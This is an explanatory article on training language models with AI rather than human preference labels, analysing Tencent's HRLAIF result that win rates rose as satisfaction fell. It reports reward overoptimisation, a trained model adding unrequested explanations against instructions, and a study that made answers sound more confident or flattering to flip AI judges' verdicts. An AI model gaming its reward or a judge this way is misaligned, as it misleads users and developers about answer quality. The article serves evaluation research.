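# The limits of AI feedback as a substitute for human feedback in training language models

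## How feedback trains a language model, and what changes when an AI gives it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that another language model makes the judgements. Developers adopted RLAIF because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. But it can have drawbacks that a simple comparison of answers does not reveal. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a chat model at Tencent on AI judgements and found that people preferred its new answers to its old ones but considered fewer of the new ones acceptable.

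### From example answers to preference labels

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of documents. This makes the model fluent but not reliably useful to someone with a request. They then train it further on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training starts from the resulting model.

Training a model to imitate example answers has limits. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers sample several answers to each prompt and have a labeller compare them. A preference label records which of two answers the labeller judged better.

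In one of the survey's examples, someone asked several models who the South African president was. One replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more careful in tone. The preference label doesn't record which of these differences led to the choice.

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern that most later work follows. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so there were far more comparisons than prompts. When two contractors compared the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time.

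### The reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every answer the model produces in training, far more than people can label. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict the labels. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward r for an answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1950s statistics, connects these numbers to the labels:

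P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point makes it 73%, a lead of two points 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the labels it has seen become as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising this loss:

loss = − average of log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

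The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the other answer, and about 2.13 when the preferred answer is two points below. The fitting process shifts the scores to reduce this loss.

The loss includes the answers and the verdict but not the reasons for it, so whatever the winning answers tend to have in common will raise the score, whether that is accuracy or a confident layout. The loss also depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no fixed zero and no point at which an answer becomes good enough. A high reward means that an answer is better than the alternatives, but all the answers could still be wrong.

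### Training the policy

In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy, written π, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (most often one called proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The quantity to maximise is

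average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved: it is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)). It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have given.

The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model and the less reward it gains. The ideal policy for this objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. One extra point of reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02, but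 a real training run stops after a set number of steps and may not get close to the ideal policy.

Developers accept this trade-off because the reward model is an approximation, fitted mostly to answers from the starting model or models like it. Its scores are unreliable for answers that differ greatly from those. Without the penalty, training can lead to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality falls. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so if the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, the policy will still drift towards it, only less far.

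*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train the policy without a separate reward model. It rearranges the equation for the ideal policy just described to express the reward in terms of the policy, as r = β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so developers can compute the loss from the preference labels and the two language models alone. Minimising this loss makes preferred answers more probable, relative to the starting model, and rejected answers less probable, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which removes the reinforcement learning stage. DPO still needs preference labels, and a wrong label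 affects the policy directly.

For tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or a program with tests, developers can also use an automatic check as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and Liu and colleagues treat it as an extension of RLHF. Developers use preference labels for the many requests whose answers can't be checked automatically.

### Putting an AI in the labeller's place

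RLAIF changes only the labelling step. An AI labeller, usually a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt, reads the two answers and picks the better one. Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which people still labelled for helpfulness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google made the plainest comparison of the two pipelines in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing answer pairs, trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, and then used each for the same kind of reinforcement learning.

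People still chose the material (Reddit posts to summarise and conversations with an assistant), the researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and three human raters ranked the finished answers in each of about 2,000 cases. This division of work is common but not universal. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), one language model wrote the conversations, a second labelled them, and a third, the AI judge, evaluated the trained models' answers. As the human check on this judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. As AI models take over more of these jobs, people have fewer chances to notice an error that the models share.

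The labelling prompt that Lee and colleagues used for summaries opens with an instruction to act as an expert rater and "output 1 or 2 to indicate which summary is better". A longer version first defines coherence, accuracy and coverage. The original post and the two summaries follow, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=" for the model to complete. The researchers took the label from the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2", so it could record a slight preference, such as 0.6 to 0.4, as well as a clear one.

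Two refinements are now routine. The first deals with position bias, a model's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the summaries, their largest labeller chose the same position again in 18% of pairs, and the smallest in 56%. So they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. If a labeller gives 0.7 to whichever summary it reads first and 0.3 to the other, each summary averages 0.5 and the pair counts as a tie. This removes the misleading preference but does not identify the better summary.

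The other refinement is to ask the model for its reasoning before its verdict. The first prompt ends in "Rationale:", and the model writes an explanation. It then makes its choice in response to a second prompt that includes the explanation. With the short instruction, this raised agreement with human labels by a little over one percentage point on each of the three tasks tested.

Li and colleagues used both refinements at Tencent. Their prompt told the labeller to explain its evaluation and then give each answer one overall score from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details". It contained the question and the two answers but no correct solution to compare them with, so on a mathematics problem the labeller had to work out the result itself or judge the answers by how they looked. This is basic RLAIF, a direct comparison with no separate check of correctness and no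 human labels.

### Cost, speed and consistency

Cost is the most obvious reason to replace human feedback with AI feedback. Banerjee and colleagues put a human-labelled example at about $1.30, an estimate from an earlier crowdworking project, and a synthetic one at one to two cents, including the writing of the conversation. Lee and colleagues, using 2023 prices, had estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label. At Tencent, labelling all the pairs among nine answers to a prompt cost ¥0.32 with an AI labeller and about ¥150 with three people per pair, though the paper's own rate of ¥6.3 per pair would make the human figure nearer ¥227. The estimates cover different work, and none includes the cost of training human labellers, but human labelling is at least ten times as expensive in all of them, and the gap has widened.

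Human feedback is also slow. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) cites a figure of about three minutes for one human evaluation. At that pace, one person would have needed more than 5,000 hours to make the roughly 105,000 helpfulness comparisons in the synthetic data of Banerjee and colleagues, which is too long for a team that revises its model every few weeks. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, add that people find it hard to judge results on tasks where AI systems outdo them, a problem that grows as models improve.

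Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. When Banerjee and colleagues put each pair to their labeller 32 times in random order, on average 92% of the votes on helpfulness and 88% of those on summaries matched the majority. These figures aren't comparable with the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors, because they measure a model's agreement with itself rather than agreement between different people, and a labeller can repeat the same mistake 32 times. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI data as the reverse. Bias is the more serious problem for a reward model, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of labels, whereas the model learns a consistent bias as if it were a preference.

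### Helpful, correct, truthful, satisfactory

Whether such a leaning does harm depends on what people want from an answer. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers that a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps solve the task, in clear language and without rambling. A truthful answer contains accurate information and does not mislead. Truthfulness covers every factual statement in the answer, including those nobody asked for. Correctness is narrower and concerns only whether the answer solves the task, for instance by giving the right number or picking the right option.

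The satisfaction rate is the share of answers that evaluators find satisfactory, judging each answer as a whole and on its own. The evaluators at Tencent could mark an answer as satisfactory only if it was honest, harmless and effectively helpful. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's, with ties usually counted as half. Like the reward, it is a relative measure.

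In the Tencent evaluation, one answer was correct but not truthful. The prompt gave a line from a famous poem in the Chinese *Book of Songs* and asked for the next one. The model trained with basic RLAIF supplied the right line, but then explained the poem and got parts of the description wrong. The explanation might have looked helpful to a reader who did not know the poem, but the evaluators marked the answer unsatisfactory. If the model had replied only that the line comes from the *Book of Songs*, the answer would have been truthful but would not have completed the task.

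Even human labellers do not weigh these qualities in a fixed way. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data for InstructGPT, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Whoever writes an AI labeller's instructions faces the same choice. To mark down an answer like the one about the poem, the AI labeller would also have to know the poem better than the model that wrote the answer.

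## The experiment in which win rate rose and satisfaction fell

The answer about the poem comes from an evaluation that Li and colleagues published in March 2024. Their paper proposes an improved way of labelling and compares it with basic RLAIF, which served as the control. The unexpected result appeared in the control arm.

### The model and its training

The team continued pre-training the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on 100 billion tokens of Chinese and English text. They then fine-tuned it on cleaned-up answers from GPT models. This gave them a starting model that could converse in either language.

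For preference training they gathered 18,500 prompts from open datasets, 55% of them in Chinese and 45% in English. The prompts included open questions, arithmetic, multiple choice, reading comprehension and harmful requests that a model should refuse. Each prompt had nine answers: one from the starting model, four from models similar to it, and four from other systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. The AI labeller was gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The set contained 666,000 pairs of answers, and the AI labels would have cost about ¥5,900.

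The team trained the reward model on four-fifths of this data, and it predicted the labels in the remaining fifth with 85% accuracy. That figure measures agreement with gpt-3.5-turbo rather than with people, who agreed with only 58.6% of the labels in a sample they checked. The team then trained the policy using proximal policy optimisation with a KL penalty, and limited every reward to between −10 and 10 to keep training stable. The average reward rose in every category of prompt, on both training and test prompts.

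### Two labels for each pair of answers

The human evaluation used 240 new prompts in Chinese, 20 in each of 12 categories. About 20 annotators from outside the company judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one or what the evaluation was for. Three reviewers voted on each result, and another checked the results and corrected them where necessary. The paper does not report how often the three agreed.

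For every pair of answers, the annotators recorded a preference (win, tie or loss) and marked each answer as satisfactory or not. They based the preference on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and also on "coherence of expression, adequacy of detail, and structural organization". To be satisfactory, an answer had to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Detail and organisation appear only in the first rule, so a fuller explanation can win a comparison between two acceptable answers but can't make an answer with a false statement satisfactory. The team added the second label because they had noticed that some models won more comparisons by mastering a certain style of answer, without any gain in knowledge or reasoning.

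### The results

The annotators judged three checkpoints of the model, saved early, midway and late in training. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Satisfactory answers, of 240 | Satisfaction rate | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 151 | 62.92% | 50% by definition |
| Early checkpoint | 150 | 62.50% | 51.45% |
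| Middle checkpoint | 140 | 58.33% | 58.13% |
| Late checkpoint | 131 | 54.58% | 54.37% |

At the middle checkpoint, the trained model won 58% of its comparisons with the starting model but gave 11 fewer satisfactory answers. By the late checkpoint, the number of satisfactory answers had dropped by another nine, and the win rate had slipped too.

Li and colleagues treated the middle checkpoint as the result of basic RLAIF because the early one had hardly changed and the late one had deteriorated. The 4.58-point fall in the paper's abstract is for the middle checkpoint. Their table gives a change of −7.92 points for the late checkpoint, but that is relative to the early checkpoint. The other changes in the table are relative to the starting model, and on that basis the late checkpoint fell by 8.33 points, or 20 answers.

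The next table compares the starting model with the middle checkpoint in each category, beginning with the largest falls in satisfaction.

| Category | Satisfaction before | Satisfaction after | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 80% | 65% | 57.5% |
| Extraction | 70% | 55% | 42.5% |
| Rewriting | 35% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Summary | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Reasoning | 40% | 30% | 52.5% |
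| Multiple choice | 60% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Open questions | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Writing | 90% | 90% | 65% |
| Code | 45% | 45% | 62.5% |
| Mathematics | 25% | 25% | 57.5% |
| Knowledge | 45% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Safety | 90% | 95% | 62.5% |

Each category has 20 prompts, so one answer is worth five points. The largest drops, in classification and extraction, are three answers each, so no single row supports a strong conclusion.

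The trained model's win rate averaged 50.4% in the six categories where satisfaction fell and 65.8% in the other six. So the preference for the new model came mostly from tasks where its answers were as acceptable as before. The grouping partly guarantees this, since an answer that has become unsatisfactory will usually lose its comparison. But open questions alone supplied more than a third of the trained model's surplus of wins, and the starting model had already satisfied the annotators on 19 of those 20 prompts, so almost none of those wins could have come from turning bad answers into good ones.

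Four of the six declining categories (classification, extraction, rewriting and summary) ask for a specific output from text the user supplies. The paper doesn't give the annotators' reasons, but on such tasks unrequested additions alone may make an answer fail.

### A haircut and a poem

In one of two evaluation examples printed in the paper, the user asks for the final cost of Molly's $25 haircut with a 15% tip. The starting model replied that it was $28.75. The model trained with basic RLAIF gave the same figure and added that the tip was $3.75, because 25 × 0.15 = 3.75. The second answer won because it explained more, but both were satisfactory, so the trained model gained a win but no advantage in satisfaction rate.

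The other example is the request for a line from the *Book of Songs*. The starting model gave only the couplet, and its answer was rated satisfactory. The trained model continued through much of the poem and then interpreted it. It described the zithers, bells and drums as the young woman's companions and as signs of her refinement, whereas on the usual reading the suitor plays them to win and please her. It also described her picking water plants at a named place that does not appear in the poem.

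In both cases the trained model gave the right answer first and then added to it. The extra sentence about the haircut was simple arithmetic that the model could do, but the commentary on the poem required knowledge it didn't have.

### How strong the finding is

A difference of 11 answers in 240 could be luck. Another 240 prompts of the same kind would have given somewhat different rates, and so would a second set of answers from the same models. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the size of a typical chance deviation. For a rate p measured on n prompts it is

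SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a standard error of 3.1 points for the starting model's satisfaction rate and 3.2 points for the middle checkpoint's. If the two rates came from separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.1² + 3.2²), or about 4.5 points. The fall of 4.58 points is about one standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much in roughly three comparisons out of ten. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which takes about two standard errors.

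That calculation is too pessimistic, because both models answered the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing such data prompt by prompt. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so comparing them on each question removes the part of the noise that they share. With yes-or-no marks, only the prompts whose status changed matter. Suppose that L answers went from satisfactory to unsatisfactory and G went the other way. The difference L − G must be 11, and the size of the fall in standard errors is

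z = (L − G) / √(L + G) = 11 / √(L + G)

The evidence is stronger if fewer prompts changed status. With 15 changes, z is 2.8, and with 61 it is 1.4. The result is significant at the 5% level only if at most 31 prompts changed, for example 21 for the worse and 10 for the better. An exact calculation, which is safer with numbers this small, lowers that limit to 25.

Li and colleagues do not report how many answers changed between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The number is at least 15, because the category table shows six categories losing a total of 13 satisfactory answers and two gaining one each. It is probably higher, since gains and losses within a category cancel out in the table.

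A rule of thumb gives a rough idea of how much higher. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. Here that would be 3.1 points, the standard error that would result if about 57 prompts had changed, 34 for the worse and 23 for the better. The fall at the middle checkpoint would then be 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual 5% significance threshold, and the fall at the late checkpoint would be 2.7, well past it. The late result would remain significant at that level even after correcting for testing three checkpoints.

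The rule may not fit this case exactly, because it comes from benchmarks such as mathematics and programming tests, not from human judgments. It may also overestimate the noise, since a policy trained from the starting model should resemble it more than most pairs of models resemble each other. Still, the plausible range is from a fall of nearly 11 points to a rise of 1.5 for the middle checkpoint, and from a fall of 14 points to a fall of 2 for the late one.

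At the middle checkpoint, the trained model's lead in win rate is at least 2.5 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At the late checkpoint, the lead is only about 1.4 standard errors, and it would be significant at the 5% level only if more than half the comparisons had been ties. The rise in preference is therefore well supported at the middle checkpoint and the fall in satisfaction at the late one, but the published figures don't establish both at either checkpoint. The claim that preference peaked and then declined has even less support, because the difference between 58.13% and 54.37% is well within the noise.

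The sequence of checkpoints adds some support. If training had no effect on satisfaction, the counts should scatter around 151. Instead they fell to 150, then 140, then 131, and the first drop was tiny, when the model had barely changed. A harm that grows with the amount of training would produce this pattern. But the three checkpoints come from a single training run and answered the same 240 prompts. Each checkpoint builds on the previous one, so a chance drift in that run could look just as steady. A second run would help to rule this out, but the paper reports none.

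A larger test would also have helped. By Wang's rule, an evaluation would need nearly 900 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 4.6 points. Fewer prompts would be enough if each model answered each one several times, because Wang found that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Either way, people would have to judge many more answers.

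The experiment had no arm trained on human labels, so the fall in satisfaction could have been a side effect of preference training in general rather than of AI labels. But the arm with improved labels ended with a satisfaction rate of 65%, which suggests that the labels mattered.

### What the benchmarks add

Li and colleagues also ran four standard benchmarks every 120 training steps. C-Eval and MMLU are multiple-choice exams in Chinese and English respectively, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks. The average score fell from 47.26 for the starting model to 39.42 after 360 steps of basic RLAIF. It fell further with longer training while the reward kept rising, which is the pattern of overoptimisation.

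Most of the 7.84-point fall probably came from the model adding explanations to its code, rather than from a loss of capability. In an appendix, the researchers report that this habit reduced its HumanEval score nearly to zero. Each prompt in the benchmark contains part of a Python function and an instruction to supply the rest without tests or explanations. In the printed example, the function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The starting model supplied the missing lines. The trained model wrote the same logic but put an introductory sentence before it and a description of the function after it, so the output would not run as a program.

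The best checkpoint of basic RLAIF scored 30.48 on HumanEval, and its overall average was close to the starting model's. A drop from 30.48 to almost zero would lower the average of the four benchmarks by about 7.5 points. If that drop had already happened by step 360, it would explain nearly all of the 7.84-point fall in the average. The other three benchmarks would then have contributed little, and basic RLAIF even improved the GSM8K score somewhat. The annotators, however, found nine of the 20 code answers satisfactory both before and after training.

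The benchmarks therefore show beyond reasonable doubt that training changed the model's behaviour. The model had learned to add explanations even when the user had forbidden them, the same habit that won the haircut comparison and spoiled the answer about the poem. The researchers call the HumanEval result a decline in its ability to follow instructions, which is a real loss for a user. But the result is poor evidence that the model knew less or reasoned worse, and it doesn't confirm that more of its answers were incorrect.

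The model clearly improved on one measure, toxicity. The researchers gave it about 6,500 prompts designed to draw out toxic remarks about minority groups, and an automatic classifier checked the replies. The toxic share fell from 1.84 per thousand before training to 0.76 per thousand after 360 steps, or from roughly 12 replies to 5.

### The nearest thing to a replication

No one appears to have repeated the Tencent experiment with people marking each answer as satisfactory or not. The human evaluation by Lee and colleagues at Google can't settle the question, because its raters ranked competing summaries and competing helpful dialogue responses, which gives only win rates. They judged answers individually only for harmlessness.

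At about the same time, Lin, Gao and colleagues at Meta found a related pattern in *FLAME* (2024). They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 3,200 answers written by people. The resulting model then scored its own answers to 20,000 further instructions, and the team trained it on those preferences with DPO. On a general test of 805 instructions, an AI judge preferred the new model's answers to the old one's 72.9% of the time, and the new answers were 64% longer.

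To measure truthfulness, the team had both models write biographies of 183 people. An automatic checker split each biography into individual facts and looked for support for each one. The share of correct facts fell from 44.7% to 42.3%, as the average biography gained 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 false ones. On two other sets of factual prompts, the share of correct facts rose on one and fell on the other, but the number of false facts per answer increased on both.

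Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained these models from published data, using substitutes for components that Meta had not released. The new model won 73.9% of comparisons, close to the original figure, but this time the share of correct facts fell on all three sets. For biographies it fell from 53.9% to 51.6%, almost as much as in Meta's experiment.

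These two studies found the same divergence between preference and truthfulness with a different model, labeller and training algorithm, so the Tencent result is less likely to have been an accident of one training run. But neither study measured satisfaction, and both used software as the judge. The share of correct facts also fell only slightly, by 0.6 to 3.2 points where it fell, and each team trained its models only once.

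Automatic fact-checkers also make errors. Amatya and colleagues had two people audit VeriScore, a checker used elsewhere in their study. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A checker with that weakness counts many true statements as false when it can't find support for them. This would most affect longer answers with more obscure details, so the biographies' accuracy may have fallen less than their scores did.

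## Why preferred answers need not be satisfactory ones

A model's win rate can rise while its satisfaction rate falls, even with no noise in the data, because win rate measures how its answers compare with another model's, while satisfaction rate measures how many of them are satisfactory on their own.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, use a simple model of how a person judges two answers. The person perceives some quality q in each answer and has a threshold r, the lowest quality they will accept:

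the person prefers A to B if q(A) > q(B)

the person rejects both if max(q(A), q(B)) < r

Suppose the threshold for an acceptable answer is 5. An answer that scores 7 beats one that scores 6, and a 3 beats a 2, but neither win changes the number of acceptable answers. Suppose also that training raises nine of ten answers from 6 to 7, perhaps through a better layout, and lowers the other from 6 to 3. The trained model wins 90% of its comparisons with the starting model, but the share of acceptable answers falls from 100% to 90%.

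### Counting the Tencent prompts

The Tencent totals work the same way. This example assumes that 13 answers became unsatisfactory and two became satisfactory, the fewest changes of status that Li and colleagues' category figures allow. It also assumes that a satisfactory answer always beats an unsatisfactory one. A win is worth one point and a tie half a point.

| Satisfactory answers to the prompt | Prompts | Points for the trained model |
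|---|---|---|
| From both models | 138 | 137.5, together with the row below |
| From neither model | 87 | (included above) |
| From the starting model only | 13 | 0 |
| From the trained model only | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 240 | 139.5 |

The total of 139.5 points corresponds to the observed win rate of 58.13%. To reach it, the trained model needed to win only 61% of the comparisons on the 225 prompts whose status did not change. If it had won half of those, its overall win rate would have been 47.7%, and both measures would have shown a decline.

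With that 61% advantage, the model could have made 43 satisfactory answers unsatisfactory, fixed no unsatisfactory ones, and still won half of all comparisons. Its satisfaction rate would have dropped by 18 percentage points.

Changing the assumptions makes little difference. If 57 prompts changed status, as Wang's rule of thumb implies, annotators would have to prefer the model's answer on 64% of the rest. If they preferred its answer on half of the 13 prompts where it went from satisfactory to unsatisfactory, the figure would be 58%.

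Li and colleagues reviewed individual cases and attributed the wins mainly to better style in answers that were already satisfactory. Some wins probably also came from pairs of unsatisfactory answers. In mathematics, each model satisfied the annotators on only five of 20 prompts, yet the trained model scored 11.5 points. If the five prompts were the same for both models, at least 6.5 of those points came from pairs of unsatisfactory answers.

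### Every win counts the same

A win rate also gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a vital one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine two models compared on three prompts. The first corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the second has better spelling and style on the other two. The second wins two of the three comparisons, but someone who values the medical correction at 100 and each stylistic improvement at 0.2 would much prefer the first.

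Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm given only better-or-worse labels can always find the model a developer would prefer, however many labels it has. Two developers with different priorities can give identical labels on every prompt, so the algorithm cannot tell them apart.

The Bradley-Terry formula estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose the better answer. Nearly everyone will choose a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with an obvious mistake, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. The formula therefore gives both improvements about the same reward, even though the second matters much more.

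An ordinary preference label records only which of two answers is better. To measure how much better, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Their valuations varied widely. A full explanation of data structures was worth 6.34 more than an answer containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", while a slightly more formal definition of the nuclear family was worth 0.13 more than the alternative. But these valuations still measure only the gap between two answers, so a high one could mean that one answer was poor and the other terrible.

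### Rating and ranking the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested how far ratings and rankings of the same answers agree. They had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and separately ranked them in pairs. Crowdworkers did the same for 500 pairs, with 13 people rating and another 13 ranking.

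The researchers then converted the ratings into rankings. An answer rated 5 beats one rated 4, and equal ratings make a tie. The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of the human comparisons and 58% of those by GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.)

| Result of the two methods | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie under one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
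| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ties account for about three-quarters of the human disagreement and 85% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so 57% of its pairs tied on ratings. Human ratings differed by an average of 1.28 points in pairs where the two methods chose opposite winners, compared with 1.58 where both chose the same winner.

Ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's rankings with the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, the human ratings and rankings agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the method made about as much difference as changing the person. The comparison is not exact, because the ratings and rankings each pool three people's judgements, which should reduce noise.

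The results for GPT-3.5 are harder to attribute to chance, because the researchers used its least random setting. When both methods produced a winner, they still produced different winners 38% of the time.

To find out what people attended to, the researchers collected written reasons for judgements on 50 pairs of answers. Their abstract reports that people favoured denser answers when rating them but more accurate answers when comparing them. One example in the paper suggests the opposite. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words and set several other rules, and both answers broke some of them. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the longer one, and one of them explained that it turned the task into a riddle while the other answer was "kind of boring". The people who rated the answers separately gave the longer one 2 out of 7, citing the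 rules it broke, and gave the other 4. The direction of the effect is therefore unclear, but in this case rating an answer by itself drew attention to the instructions, while comparing answers drew attention to what made one more interesting.

The method also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model selected the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and people compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

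In direct comparisons, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% without selection to 39.2% with the ratings-based reward model and 45.1% with the rankings-based one. When people rated each answer separately and the higher rating won, the ratings-based model gained 5.0 points and the rankings-based model 4.3, so the rankings-based model no longer led. With a different type of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge, the order depended on the evaluation method, with ratings-based selection ahead by 5.7 points on ratings and rankings-based selection ahead by 3.4 points on rankings.

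A model trained on comparisons may therefore look best when people evaluate it by comparisons, which is how most developers test models trained with RLHF or RLAIF. Rating each answer separately is a partial check, but it doesn't give a satisfaction rate until someone decides which rating is good enough.

### What each measure is good for

Comparisons can show that one good answer is slightly better than another, which a yes-or-no label would miss, and people find them easier to make. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. Choosing cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

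However, asking annotators to choose between translations barely improved their agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on English-to-German translations was 0.23 when annotators judged single translations, 0.24 when they simply chose between translations, and 0.36 when they marked errors in translations shown side by side. The side-by-side view also made annotators more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, annotators marked the same words and gave the same category and severity 67% of the time, up from 24%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from seeing another answer, which an evaluator can do while still judging each answer against a fixed standard.

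That standard can drift, which is a serious weakness of absolute labels. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. They included only pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It averaged 17.1% over the whole sample. Individual voters became harsher too, so newcomers alone can't explain the rise. In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of wins showed no trend.

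Across the whole site, the models improved, but voters were no more likely to be satisfied because they had come to expect more. The researchers estimate that an average model from August 2024 would win about 78% of comparisons with an average model from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% of the time in August 2024.

Satisfaction rates from different periods are therefore not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift by measuring how much verdicts on other unchanged models had changed in the same month. The Tencent evaluation was less exposed to this problem because its annotators judged the old and new answers in pairs.

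A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how good or bad an answer is. An answer with one wrong date fails alongside complete nonsense, and two careful people may set the threshold in different places. The label can show little improvement on easy prompts, such as the open questions in the Tencent evaluation.

When the judge is an AI, absolute scores are also harder to manipulate than direct comparisons. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answer that an AI judge had rated lower to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of cases with separate scores.

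Part of that stability could come from coarse scoring, since a judge that gives most answers the same score has few rankings to reverse. But in a further test, the researchers made answers that broke formatting instructions sound more confident. Two large judges then became much worse at picking the compliant answer in direct comparisons, while their separate scores stayed about as accurate.

Some developers combine the two kinds of label. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human preference labels, let annotators choose "Neither response is valid" when both answers are so bad that picking a winner is pointless. This option still matters with recent models. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day public test, voters rejected both answers in 129 of 1,291 counted votes.

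Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use such rejections to give the reward the fixed zero that an ordinary reward model lacks. If a person can choose any answer or reject them all, the reward becomes

R(answer) = log(P(person chooses the answer) / P(person rejects all))

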